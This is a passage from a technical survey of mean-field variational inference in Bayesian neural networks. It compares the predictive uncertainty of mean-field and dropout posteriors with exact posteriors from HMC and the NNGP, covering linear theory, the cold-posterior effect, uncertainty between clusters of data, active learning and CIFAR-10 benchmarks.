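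Correcting the variances of the weights would make the predictions worse in this example. According to *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, a factorised approximation to a correlated distribution can match at most one of the variances of the individual weights, their precisions, and the determinant of the covariance, which measures overall volume. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) matches the precisions. A method that matched the variances instead would give each of the two weights a variance of 0.505, and the predictive variance along the data would be about 50 times the true value instead of about twice.

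Accurate weight variances do not guarantee an accurate predictive variance. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) gives a condition under which mean-field inference recovers the variances of weights that lie between −1 and 1. Roughly, the squared interactions between weights must add up to much less than the number of weights, P. In the example, the interactions are the off-diagonal entries 98/P, whose squares add up to about 9,600 regardless of P, so the sum is much less than P when P is large. As P grows, the mean-field variance of each weight does approach the exact value, but the predictive variance along the data approaches 99 times the exact value.

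### Averages over directions and over inputs

If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average predictive variance is proportional to the sum of the weights' variances. That sum is too small under q, so q underestimates the average predictive variance, as in the traditional account. In the two-weight example, the sum is 0.04 under q and 1.01 under the exact posterior.

Odgers and colleagues also average the ratio of variational to exact predictive variance over the P axes of the exact posterior, and this average is always exactly 1. In the correlated two-weight example from the first section of the report, the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. In the 1,024-weight example, one ratio is 90.3 and the other 1,023 are 0.913. They prove the result but say that they can't explain it intuitively. One explanation is that q is already at its best overall scale. If one multiplies all the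 variances of q by a common factor c, the part of KL(q ‖ p) that changes is

½ (c × sum of the ratios − P ln c)

This is smallest when c equals P divided by the sum of the ratios. Since q is optimal, c must be 1, so the ratios add up to P.

If the data determine only k of the P directions in weight space, the ratio of approximate to exact predictive variance, averaged over those k directions, can't exceed P/k. The approximate variance can therefore be far too large on average at the data only when there are many more weights than data directions. If the data instead add a precision of 98 along every direction except the diagonal, again with 1,024 weights, the approximate variance is only 0.1% too large along the data directions but 99 times too small along the diagonal.

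Overparametrised models are closer to the first case. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) shows that in a Bayesian linear model, n observations can determine at most n directions in weight space, and the posterior keeps the prior variance in all the others. A linear model with a million weights and 60,000 observations therefore has at least 940,000 directions that the data provide no information about.

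The main theorem is about test inputs drawn from the training inputs themselves. The proof takes three steps:

1. The average of xxᵀ over the N training inputs is (σ²/N)(Λ − αI), which follows from the formula for Λ.
2. Averaging xᵀCx over the training inputs therefore gives (σ²/N)(P − α Σ_j C_jj) for the exact posterior. The same calculation for q gives (σ²/N)(P − α Σ_j d_j), because each product Λ_jj d_j equals 1.
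3. The variational average minus the exact average is (σ²α/N) Σ_j (C_jj − d_j), which is never negative because no d_j exceeds C_jj.

The excess variance at the training inputs is thus proportional to the total shortfall in the variances of the weights. In linear regression, the familiar underestimate of the weight variances therefore implies an overestimate of the predictive variance at these inputs. The proof also works if the weights have different prior variances, with α replaced by a separate factor α_j for each weight.

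The theorem is about an average, so it allows exceptions at individual training inputs. Suppose the two-weight example gains one observation, at an input of length 1 perpendicular to the other training inputs. The exact variance at this input drops from 1 to 0.5, but the variational variance is 0.0198, about 25 times too small. An unusual training example can therefore get far too little uncertainty, even though the variational variance averaged over all 99 training inputs is too high (0.0198, against an exact average of 0.0150).

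### Cooling the variational posterior

If the variance is too large at inputs near the training data, lowering the temperature T should help. Odgers and colleagues cool the whole posterior instead of tempering the likelihood, because the variational mean is already exact and only cooling preserves it. This multiplies every variance by T.

In the worked example, the temperature that gives the right variance along the data is 0.505 with two weights and 0.011 with 1,024. Across the data, it is 50 with two weights and 1.1 with 1,024. Correcting the variance along the data in the larger model by tempering the likelihood would require a temperature of 1/1,024, much lower than 0.011, because this sharpens only the data's contribution.

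Their first experiment used the same kind of data, confined to a single line, and models with 2 and 1,024 weights. They measured the negative log-likelihood of test labels over 10,000 repetitions. The prior and the noise level were those that had generated the data, so a wrong model can't explain the results. For test inputs on the line, the best T was below 1 for both models, but it was much lower and the improvement much greater with 1,024 weights. For inputs perpendicular to the line, the best T was above 1 with 2 weights and about 1 with 1,024.

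Setting T too low hurt predictions much less than setting it too high. With 1,024 weights, using only the mean weights, which corresponds to T = 0, gave far better predictions for inputs on the line than the variational posterior at T = 1. The mean weights also do better in the worked example. If the test labels follow the exact predictive distribution, with a noise variance of 1, the negative log-likelihood at an input of length 1 is 0.083 nats above the optimum for the mean-field prediction and 0.00003 nats above it for the mean weights alone. A better score at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence that the remaining variance is right, because a prediction with no weight uncertainty would score nearly as well.

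Cooling also can't improve the ranking of inputs by their uncertainty, because it multiplies the part of the predictive variance that comes from the weights by the same T everywhere, which leaves their order unchanged. In the worked example, q gives all inputs of length 1 the same variance at every temperature, whereas the exact posterior has 99 times more variance across the data than along it. At T = 0.011, the 1,024-weight model's variance is correct along the data but 99 times too small across it. An out-of-distribution test that relied on this variance would do no better than chance on inputs of length 1.

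In their second experiment, Odgers and colleagues fitted a curve, sin(x)/x, instead of straight lines. The model was a weighted sum of radial basis functions (RBFs), bell-shaped bumps centred at different points, and the weights were again the only unknowns. The exact posterior made similar predictions with 16 bumps and with 1,024. The mean-field predictions were close to the exact ones with 16 bumps, but with 1,024 their error bands were far too wide around the data, and lowering T narrowed them. When there are many bumps, neighbouring ones overlap heavily and act almost like copies of one feature. Foong, Burt and colleagues had earlier used 21 bumps in *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) and found that mean-field inference was overconfident about the weights but quite accurate in its predictions. The 2026 results suggest that this accuracy depended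 on the small number of bumps.

For the third experiment, Odgers and colleagues used several regression datasets from the UCI repository, which Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) had also used in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* to study gaps between clusters of data. Odgers and colleagues sorted each dataset by one input variable, set aside one end as the out-of-distribution test set, and divided the rest at random into training data and an in-distribution test set. The model had 500 RBFs, and they set the noise level, the prior precision and the width of the RBFs by gradient ascent on the exact evidence. Both posteriors have formulas, so optimisation error does not affect the comparison.

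They then searched a grid of 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, on 15 different splits of the data. Because closeness can be defined in several ways, they repeated the search with five measures, including the KL divergence in both directions and the squared difference between variances. On every dataset and by every measure, the best temperature was below 1 for the training inputs and the in-distribution test inputs. It was always higher for the out-of-distribution inputs, and often above 1, so no single temperature was best for both test sets.

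The UCI experiment shows that cooling can move mean-field predictions closer to the exact posterior's. It doesn't measure distance to the test labels, so it doesn't show whether the exact posterior predicts well. Odgers and colleagues present this effect of cooling as one cause of the cold posterior effect, alongside others that don't involve mean-field inference, such as data augmentation or a poorly chosen prior.

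### Does the result extend to deep networks?

The only neural networks in the 2026 paper are two small ones that Odgers and colleagues trained with IVON on a noisy sine curve with one input. Both had a depth of 2, with widths of 16 and 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider network had much wider error bands where there was training data.

This result agrees with the linear theory but doesn't test it directly, because the comparison includes no exact posterior, such as one from HMC or the NNGP. It shows only that the wide network is less certain than the narrow one, not that it is less certain than it should be. Some of the difference could come from the prior, since a wider network has a wider prior predictive unless the prior variance of each weight shrinks with the width. IVON's final variances also depend partly on the starting curvature h₀, as the CIFAR-10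 runs showed. In their conference slides, Odgers and colleagues call the extension to deep learning a conjecture.

A reasonable argument supports the conjecture. Close to a trained solution, a network's output changes almost linearly with small changes in the weights, so the network behaves like a linear regression whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Odgers and colleagues point out that the loss of a trained deep network is typically sharp in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. The same structure produced the largest errors in the linear case.

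Several parts of the linear analysis no longer hold when the model changes, however. The variational mean is no longer exact. In the networks that Coker and colleagues studied, both the mean and the variance revert to the prior, and cooling by a factor T can correct the variance but not the mean. The exact posterior is also no longer Gaussian, so the variational variance of a single weight is not always an underestimate. On non-Gaussian examples from Bayesian statistics, Margossian and Saul found that mean-field variances were too small on average but not for every variable.

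A network also learns its features, so training can change the correlations between its weights. In linear regression, the inputs fix these correlations before training starts. David MacKay argued in 1992 that ignoring correlations was unacceptable because they are strong in neural networks. Hinton and van Camp replied in 1993 that variational training would push the noise in the weights toward independence. The 2021 talk by Foong and colleagues recounts this exchange. If Hinton and van Camp were right, training would tend to find solutions where the mean-field approximation does less harm, much as rotating the data onto a coordinate axis removes the error in the worked example. The experiments by Odgers and colleagues can't detect this effect because they use fixed features.

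The theorems also describe the q that maximises the ELBO. A large network that stops short of this optimum, as the accurate IVON run on CIFAR-10 did, need not have too much variance at familiar inputs. Odgers and colleagues also do not test classification, where weight noise affects the average probabilities as well as the spread around them.

If the conjecture holds, a better approximation would have to treat the directions that the data determine separately from the rest. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) builds such a posterior for deep networks, with one part for weight changes that alter the outputs on the training data and another for changes that alter them only elsewhere. Odgers and colleagues suggest that excess variance at familiar inputs may explain why posteriors of this kind have done well, but they don't test this explanation.

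## Uncertainty between clusters of data, and the effect of depth

In linear regression, the predictive variance along any line of inputs is an upward-opening parabola, so between two clusters of training inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at the clusters. A neural network, however, can fit training inputs clustered near x = −1 and x = 1 with many curves that spread apart between the clusters. One would therefore expect its exact posterior predictive to be narrow at the clusters and wide in the gap.

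A variational method can miss this for two reasons. The family may contain no distribution with that shape, in which case no optimiser, prior or amount of training helps. Or the family may contain one, but another member has a higher ELBO. Foong, Burt and colleagues examine the two cases separately in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019, revised 2020).

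### The limit with one hidden layer

One way to get extra variance in the gap is to add a tent-shaped bump of random height to the output. Three ReLU units are enough:

tent(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

This function is 1 at x = 0 and zero at and beyond both clusters. If the three output weights are h, −2h and h, where h is random with variance v, the output has variance v in the middle of the gap and zero at the clusters. The variance is zero at the clusters only because the weights vary together. If they are instead independent with the same variances, the output variance is still v at x = 0 but 8v at x = 1, where the data should have constrained the function.

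Foong and colleagues gave the same explanation in their 2019 workshop paper on "in-between" uncertainty. They fitted a network with 50 tanh units to two clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. The error bars widened in the gap between the clusters when they used HMC or a variational Gaussian with correlations between all the weights, but the mean-field error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data.

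The later paper has a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, one on each side of it, and a third input r on the same line that is closer to the origin than either. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same holds on a line parallel to one of the coordinate axes, with the point where that coordinate is zero in place of the origin. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.14 between them, whatever the width, the prior or the training procedure. The proof goes as follows:

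1. Split the variance into two parts, the average variance of the output when the first-layer weights are known, and the variance of the output's mean as those weights change.
2. For known first-layer weights, the output weights are independent, so the variance is Σ Var(w_i) ReLU(a_i)² plus the variance of the bias, where a_i is the weighted sum that enters unit i. Each squared ReLU is flat on one side and a parabola on the other, so the whole sum is convex. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its end values.
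3. The second part is Σ E[w_i]² Var(ReLU(a_i)). Its terms need not be convex. However, each unit has a side of the origin on which its variance grows with distance and is at least as large as at the same distance on the other side. Its variance at r is therefore at most its variance at whichever of p and q lies on that side.
4. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Correlated output weights would add negative covariance terms in step 2, which is how the tent gets its shape.

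The theorem matters only if the exact posterior of such a network is uncertain in the gap. To check, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 ReLU units on data with two inputs and clusters around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). HMC and the NNGP gave almost identical predictions, with a much larger standard deviation near the origin than at the data. The mean-field network was as confident between the clusters as at them. Foong and colleagues saw similar behaviour on lines between random pairs of clusters in five dimensions, although the theorem covers only certain lines.

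### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is normally used only during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed also dropping random units at prediction time and using the spread of the predictions over repeated passes as the uncertainty. They interpret dropout training as variational inference, where q randomly sets columns of the fitted weight matrices to zero and weight decay acts as the KL term.

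The interpretation is loose. This q puts all its probability on a finite number of points, to which a continuous posterior assigns probability zero, so Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) call the variational objective ill-defined in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. According to *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), a single vector of weights determines where the points lie, and the dropout rate the user picks controls their probabilities.

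With one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the first-layer weights are fixed, so only the convex part of the variance remains. Foong and colleagues conclude that the dropout variance is convex along every line, including lines that miss the origin. A convex variance can still grow outward from the data. Gal and Ghahramani's main regression example forecast atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond the last training date, so it couldn't have exposed the problem in the gap between clusters.

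### What a second hidden layer makes possible

In a network with two hidden layers, a single unit in the second layer can compute the tent, using weights with very small variances. The random height h is then that unit's output weight. Because this takes one random weight instead of three correlated ones, a mean-field q can represent it.

Foong and colleagues turn this idea into a general theorem. For any continuous mean function g(x) and any continuous non-negative variance function h(x) on a bounded region, there is a mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers that matches both as closely as one likes. The construction needs only two units in the second layer:

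- The first unit computes g(x) minus its minimum. Its output weight is almost exactly 1, and the output bias adds the minimum back.
- The second unit computes √h(x), and its output weight is N(0, 1), so it adds variance h(x) and nothing to the mean.

All the other weights are nearly deterministic, and a wide enough first layer can approximate both functions. Foong and colleagues tested the result by fitting the variance of networks with 50 units per layer directly to a target with a peak in the gap, instead of optimizing the ELBO. With one hidden layer, both the mean-field and dropout networks underestimated the target near the origin and overestimated it further out. With two hidden layers, both could fit it.

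A similar theorem holds for dropout, but only if the inputs are never dropped. Otherwise, a network with one input drops it with probability p, and then the output is the same for every x. If p is 0.1 and the standard deviation is below 0.1 at two values of x, the predicted means there can differ by at most 0.9, however deep the network.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, go further and match the whole predictive density. One random weight or bias supplies noise, and the rest of the network learns the function that turns this noise into draws from the desired distribution. They also show how correlations arise in deep linear networks. If a₁, a₂ and c are independent weights, the products a₁c and a₂c are correlated because they share c. With three layers of weights, every pair of entries in the product of the weight matrices can be correlated. They conclude that one can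 make a mean-field network deeper instead of using the extra computation needed to model correlations between weights.

These theorems give only limited support to mean-field inference. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may need a huge width and very small weight variances, and that its ELBO may be very low, so variational inference may not find it. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) add in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that both constructions depend on some weights having almost no variance, so the network is no longer random throughout. They prove that for a prediction with n outputs, n random biases in an otherwise ordinary network suffice, whereas a finite layer in which every weight is random can destroy information about the input. On this reading, the theorems favour making a few weights random rather than putting independent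 noise on all of them.

### Farquhar and colleagues' evidence for depth

Farquhar and colleagues also looked for signs that correlations matter less in deeper networks. They ran HMC on a two-class toy problem with 500 training points, using networks of 1 to 10 hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each. They fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of the posterior, one with all correlations between weights and the other with none. The gap between the two was large for one hidden layer and shrank quickly with depth.

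This experiment has two weaknesses. The HMC runs started from a mean-field solution, which may have steered them towards peaks where correlations are weak. The experiment also compares distributions over weights, and a small difference there can mean a large difference in predictions. In the linear network of width 10,000 discussed earlier, the correlations that produce the entire predictive mean amount to only about half a nat in total.

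On the 150 flowers of the Iris dataset, the full Gaussian had a lower test loss than the mean-field one with one hidden layer, and the two were level in deeper networks. Each network had only four units per layer, and the averages include only the best 10 of 100 training runs. For ImageNet, Farquhar and colleagues collected published results from 2018 and 2019:

| Network | Method | Correlations | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error |
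|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | none | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | structured | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG-Diag | none | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG-Diag | none | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are variational methods, while SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that an ordinary optimiser visits. Farquhar and colleagues describe the differences within SWAG as marginal. That is fair for accuracy, but SWAG's calibration error is at least twice as large without correlations as with them. VOGN and Noisy K-FAC differ in more than their correlations, so the first two rows are weak evidence about the effect of correlations alone. No exact posterior is available to compare with any of these results.

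### Which distribution the ELBO selects

The expected log-likelihood depends on the network's output only at the training inputs, so extra variance in the gap between clusters does not increase it. The approximate posterior keeps that variance only if the KL term stays small.

The tent shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are a few observations at x = −1 and x = 1, all with y = 0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and every weight and bias has a N(0, 1) prior. Computing the tent in the second layer takes eleven weights and biases with small variances. With σ = 0.01 for each, the KL term is about 51 nats, and the output has a standard deviation of about 1 in the middle of the gap and at most about 0.03 at the data. A second q for the same network leaves every weight and bias at the prior except the output weight, with mean 0 and σ = 0.02, and the output bias, with mean 0 and σ =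 0.015. Its output has a standard deviation of about 0.03 both at the data and in the gap. This q fits the observations about as well with a KL term of only 7 nats, so its ELBO is more than 40 nats higher. This is another case of over-pruning, which here removes the uncertainty in the gap.

There might be a way to produce the variance with a smaller KL divergence, so an experiment is needed. In 2020, Foong and colleagues compared networks of 1 to 10 hidden layers, with 50 units per layer, on the two-cluster data. They divided the standard deviation of the NNGP by that of the variational network at 300 points along the line through the clusters. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio above 1 means the variational network is overconfident. They adjusted the prior at each depth so that the standard deviation of its functions at the clusters stayed between 10 and 15.

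HMC agreed closely with the NNGP for one and two hidden layers. It was not run on deeper networks because convergence was hard to ensure. Both the mean-field network and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about 10 between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Greater depth did not help. A narrower prior reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but worsened the underconfidence at the data, especially in deep networks. Odgers and colleagues cite the workshop paper as an example of uncertainty being underestimated away from the data and overestimated near it.

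Poor optimisation could also produce these results. To test this, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers directly to the NNGP's mean and variance, so that it began with the right uncertainty in the gap. They then replaced this loss with the ELBO in steps of 10%, and finished with 100,000 iterations on the ELBO alone. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared. Since the optimiser moved away from a good solution, this suggests that the objective is at least part of the cause.

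Farquhar and colleagues report a deeper mean-field network whose error bars widened between the clusters, though less than those of HMC. It had three hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on 1,500 points. But they tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and used 65, so the example doesn't show what maximizing the ordinary ELBO would produce.

More recent evidence on dropout agrees with the 2020 results. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained dropout networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a small network sampled with a form of HMC both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance stayed roughly constant everywhere for each of several random seeds. Pooling the dropout predictions across seeds brought the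 variance profile closer to those of the Gaussian process and the HMC network. The three models had different priors and activations, so the differences in their uncertainty can't be attributed to dropout alone.

### Where the missing uncertainty matters

Standard test sets don't reveal the problem, because their inputs come from the same regions as the training inputs. In their 2019 workshop paper, Foong and colleagues therefore sorted several UCI regression datasets by one input at a time and held out the middle third. The mean-field networks were among the best methods on ordinary random splits, but on the new splits they failed badly on two datasets, energy and naval, where they did about as poorly as a network with a single value for each weight. The linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a correlated Gaussian around the trained weights and treats the network as linear in them,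 avoided these failures. Testing between clusters has since become common, for instance in *ELBOing Stein* (2024).

Active learning depends directly on this kind of uncertainty, because the model chooses which examples someone should label next. Foong and colleagues used the naval dataset, which has 11,934 records with 14 inputs each. Each run began with five random labelled records and added 50 more, one at a time, always the one with the highest predictive variance. They retrained the networks from scratch after every addition. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1:

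| Model and choice of records | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| NNGP, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| mean-field, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

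With exact inference, choosing records by variance cut the error to about a third of that from random choice. With a mean-field network of one hidden layer, the same method gave six times the error of random choice. The records form clusters, and the mean-field method never chose any from the clusters nearest the origin. At the end, the network's variance was lowest at those clusters and highest at distant ones it had already sampled heavily. With dropout, the variance did not fall at clusters that had been sampled often, so the method kept returning to them. Adding layers improved the mean-field choices, but with four layers they were still only as good as random ones.

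It is less clear how far this carries over to large classifiers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to the outputs from which a classifier computes its probabilities, not to its final decisions. The theorem also weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows, because its bound on the variance inside a box around the origin is the sum of the variances at all the corners, and a box in 10 dimensions has 1,024 corners. The failure still occurred on the naval data, which have 14 inputs, but most of their variation lies along a single direction, so many records lie roughly between others. The problem is most pressing for data of this kind and for tasks with few inputs, such as predicting measurements at unobserved places and times or tuning another model's settings.

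## Variational predictions compared with exact Bayesian ones

Most papers on variational networks score the predictions against test labels because no exact posterior is available for comparison. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but a good score can come from an accurate posterior or from an error in the posterior that happens to improve the score. Telling these apart requires a reference posterior, which researchers have computed for only a few networks.

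### Small problems

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with HMC on problems with one or two inputs. The methods included Bayes by Backprop, dropout and ensembles of ordinary networks. For regression, each network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and the noise level was fixed at its true value.

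In one task, the labels followed the curve 0.1x³ plus noise, and the 80 training inputs lay between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4. HMC's error bars widened in the gap between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation gave the same predictive mean with far less variance. On test inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4, probabilistic backpropagation had an average log-likelihood of −0.25, better than HMC's −0.42. The true curve is almost flat in the gap and the predictive mean happened to follow it, so the unjustified confidence improved the log-likelihood.

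A second task used a curve whose variation matched the prior better, with 80 training points in two outer regions and only two in the middle. The table gives some of the results. Stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) is a variant of HMC that uses less computation and estimates gradients from minibatches. The matrix Gaussian is a variational posterior with correlations between weights.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average log-likelihood | Labels inside the 95% interval | Average interval width |
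|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Matrix Gaussian | 1.70 | −26.7 | 64% | 1.47 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.1 | 46% | 1.67 |

The intervals from Bayes by Backprop are almost as wide on average as HMC's but contain only about half as many of the labels. Much of its error therefore comes from the predictive mean and from which inputs get wide intervals. HMC does score near the top here, though SGHMC has a better log-likelihood despite a worse predictive mean and intervals almost 50% wider than HMC's.

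Yao and colleagues also found that variational families with correlations did not reliably come closer to HMC. They suggest that the exact posteriors in their tasks lacked the dependencies these families can represent.

### HMC for an image classifier

Results from networks with 50 units may not hold for image classifiers. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also ran it on a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

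They changed the image network so that it had a well-defined posterior. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its minibatch, with a normalisation that treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function made HMC accept more of its proposed moves. They trained on a random subset of the 50,000 images, with 40,960 images so that it divided evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

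HMC users must choose how long to follow the simulated particle before taking a sample. If the posterior were a Gaussian with the same standard deviation α in every direction, the particle would oscillate with a period of 2πα, and its position after a quarter of a period would be independent of its starting point. Izmailov and colleagues used this length, πα/2, and set α to the prior's standard deviation because most weights had a posterior about as wide as the prior.

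For CIFAR-10, with a prior variance of 1/5, each sample took 70,248 steps and roughly an hour, and every step needed a gradient over the whole training set. Three chains of 290 samples, with the first 50 of each discarded, left 720 samples. The three chains together took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for an ordinary training run.

All the methods that need less compute also ran at T = 1 on the same images. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to minibatch gradient steps, so the weights it visits roughly follow the posterior. The deep ensemble averaged the predictions of 50 networks trained with SGD from different random starts.

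The mean-field posterior started with means from a network trained with SGD and a variance of 0.01 for every weight. It was trained for 300 epochs with Adam, and each prediction averaged 50 draws from it. With the prior variance of 0.2, the starting variance alone gives a KL term of about 1 nat per weight, or roughly 280,000 nats for the network's 270,000 weights. The KL budget for 40,960 images in ten classes is about 94,000 nats. To reach the maximum of the ELBO, training would have had to widen the weight distributions considerably, so the results may reflect this training recipe as much as the mean-field family.

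### Distance from the HMC predictions

Izmailov and colleagues measured closeness to HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If HMC gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another method gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation for that image is 0.2.

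They computed both on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with blur, noise and other corruptions at five intensities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, which indicates how consistent the reference is across chains.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
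| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The mean-field network and HMC predicted different classes for about 1,125 of the 10,000 ordinary test images. The ensemble differed from HMC on about 850, and a single HMC chain differed from the other two on about 600. If 600 is the smallest difference one can expect, the mean-field network closed about 40% of the gap between a single SGD network and HMC, and the ensemble closed about 70%.

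The ensemble is not usually considered a Bayesian method, yet it was closer to the Bayesian predictions than mean-field inference on every measure in the table. Its networks come from different random starts and so can reach different peaks of the posterior, whereas a single Gaussian stays around one peak. The ensemble also took 25,000 training epochs, while the mean-field network took 800, including the SGD run that supplied its means. We can't tell from this result which method would come closer with equal computation.

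Ensembles and SGLD perform about equally well. The paper's discussion ranks the ensemble ahead of SGLD on total variation for ordinary images, but SGLD is slightly better in the reported values (0.110 against 0.115).

### Closeness to HMC and quality of prediction

HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on both CIFAR datasets and on the film reviews. On five small regression datasets, it was generally as good as or better than the alternatives, one of which was a variational method. On these results, the exact posterior looks like a good target for approximation.

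The methods rank differently on calibration. On CIFAR-10 the HMC predictions were underconfident, with confidence lower than their accuracy. The mean-field network and the ensemble were more confident than HMC and better calibrated, although SGLD's calibration curve was closer to HMC's. The mean-field network was also particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

The direction of this difference is surprising because, in linear-regression theory, mean-field inference gives too much variance, not too little, for inputs like the training data. One reason may be that a mean-field posterior around one SGD solution does not capture the disagreement between distant solutions. For some test images, successive HMC samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and then near 0. The average of the samples was not overconfident, although individual samples often were.

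On the corrupted images, HMC reached 70.9% accuracy, about as bad as a single SGD network, and the SGD network was better at high corruption intensities. The mean-field network reached 75.4% and SGLD 78.8%. Among the minibatch samplers, the one closest to HMC on these images was less accurate than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

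They reproduced the effect on MNIST with a network of two hidden layers, adding Gaussian noise to the test digits. At a noise scale of 3, an SGD network was nearly 60% accurate and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Each HMC sample fits the training data less well than an SGD solution. Averaging over many samples made up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap.

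A linear model suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a pixel is black in every training image. The data then contain no information about its weight, so the exact posterior keeps the prior for that weight, while SGD with weight decay drives it towards zero. If noise in a test image makes the pixel nonzero, each draw from the posterior adds a random amount to the output, but the SGD weight adds almost nothing. A mean-field posterior that maximizes the ELBO would also keep the prior for this weight. The mean-field network's better result on corrupted images may therefore be partly due to its initialization with small variance around an SGD solution.

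The exact posterior, sampled with HMC, was somewhat better than the ensemble at detecting images from other datasets. Using top-class confidence as the score, HMC separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, the AUROCs were 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised detector based on distances between the network's internal activations reached 0.991 on house numbers and 0.882 on CIFAR-100, so variational inference would not be the best available method for this task even if it matched HMC exactly.

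### Whether HMC had converged

These comparisons assume that the HMC samples represent the exact posterior, which HMC guarantees only in the limit of an infinitely long run. Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains cover the same region. On CIFAR-10, 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R̂ below 1.1, and on the film reviews 98% did. R̂ was much larger for some individual weights, so the chains had clearly not mixed in weight space. This matters less for predictions, because very different weights can give the same function.

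Sharma and colleagues reanalysed the published samples, focusing on corrupted images, where differences between chains should be easier to see. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60% under some corruptions. To test how much of this disagreement came from the limited number of samples, they simulated new chains by resampling the first with replacement. The simulated chains agreed with each other on more than 94% of images in every test set. The real chains also differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, and the second chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption. Sharma and colleagues concluded that each chain had explored only part of the posterior predictive.

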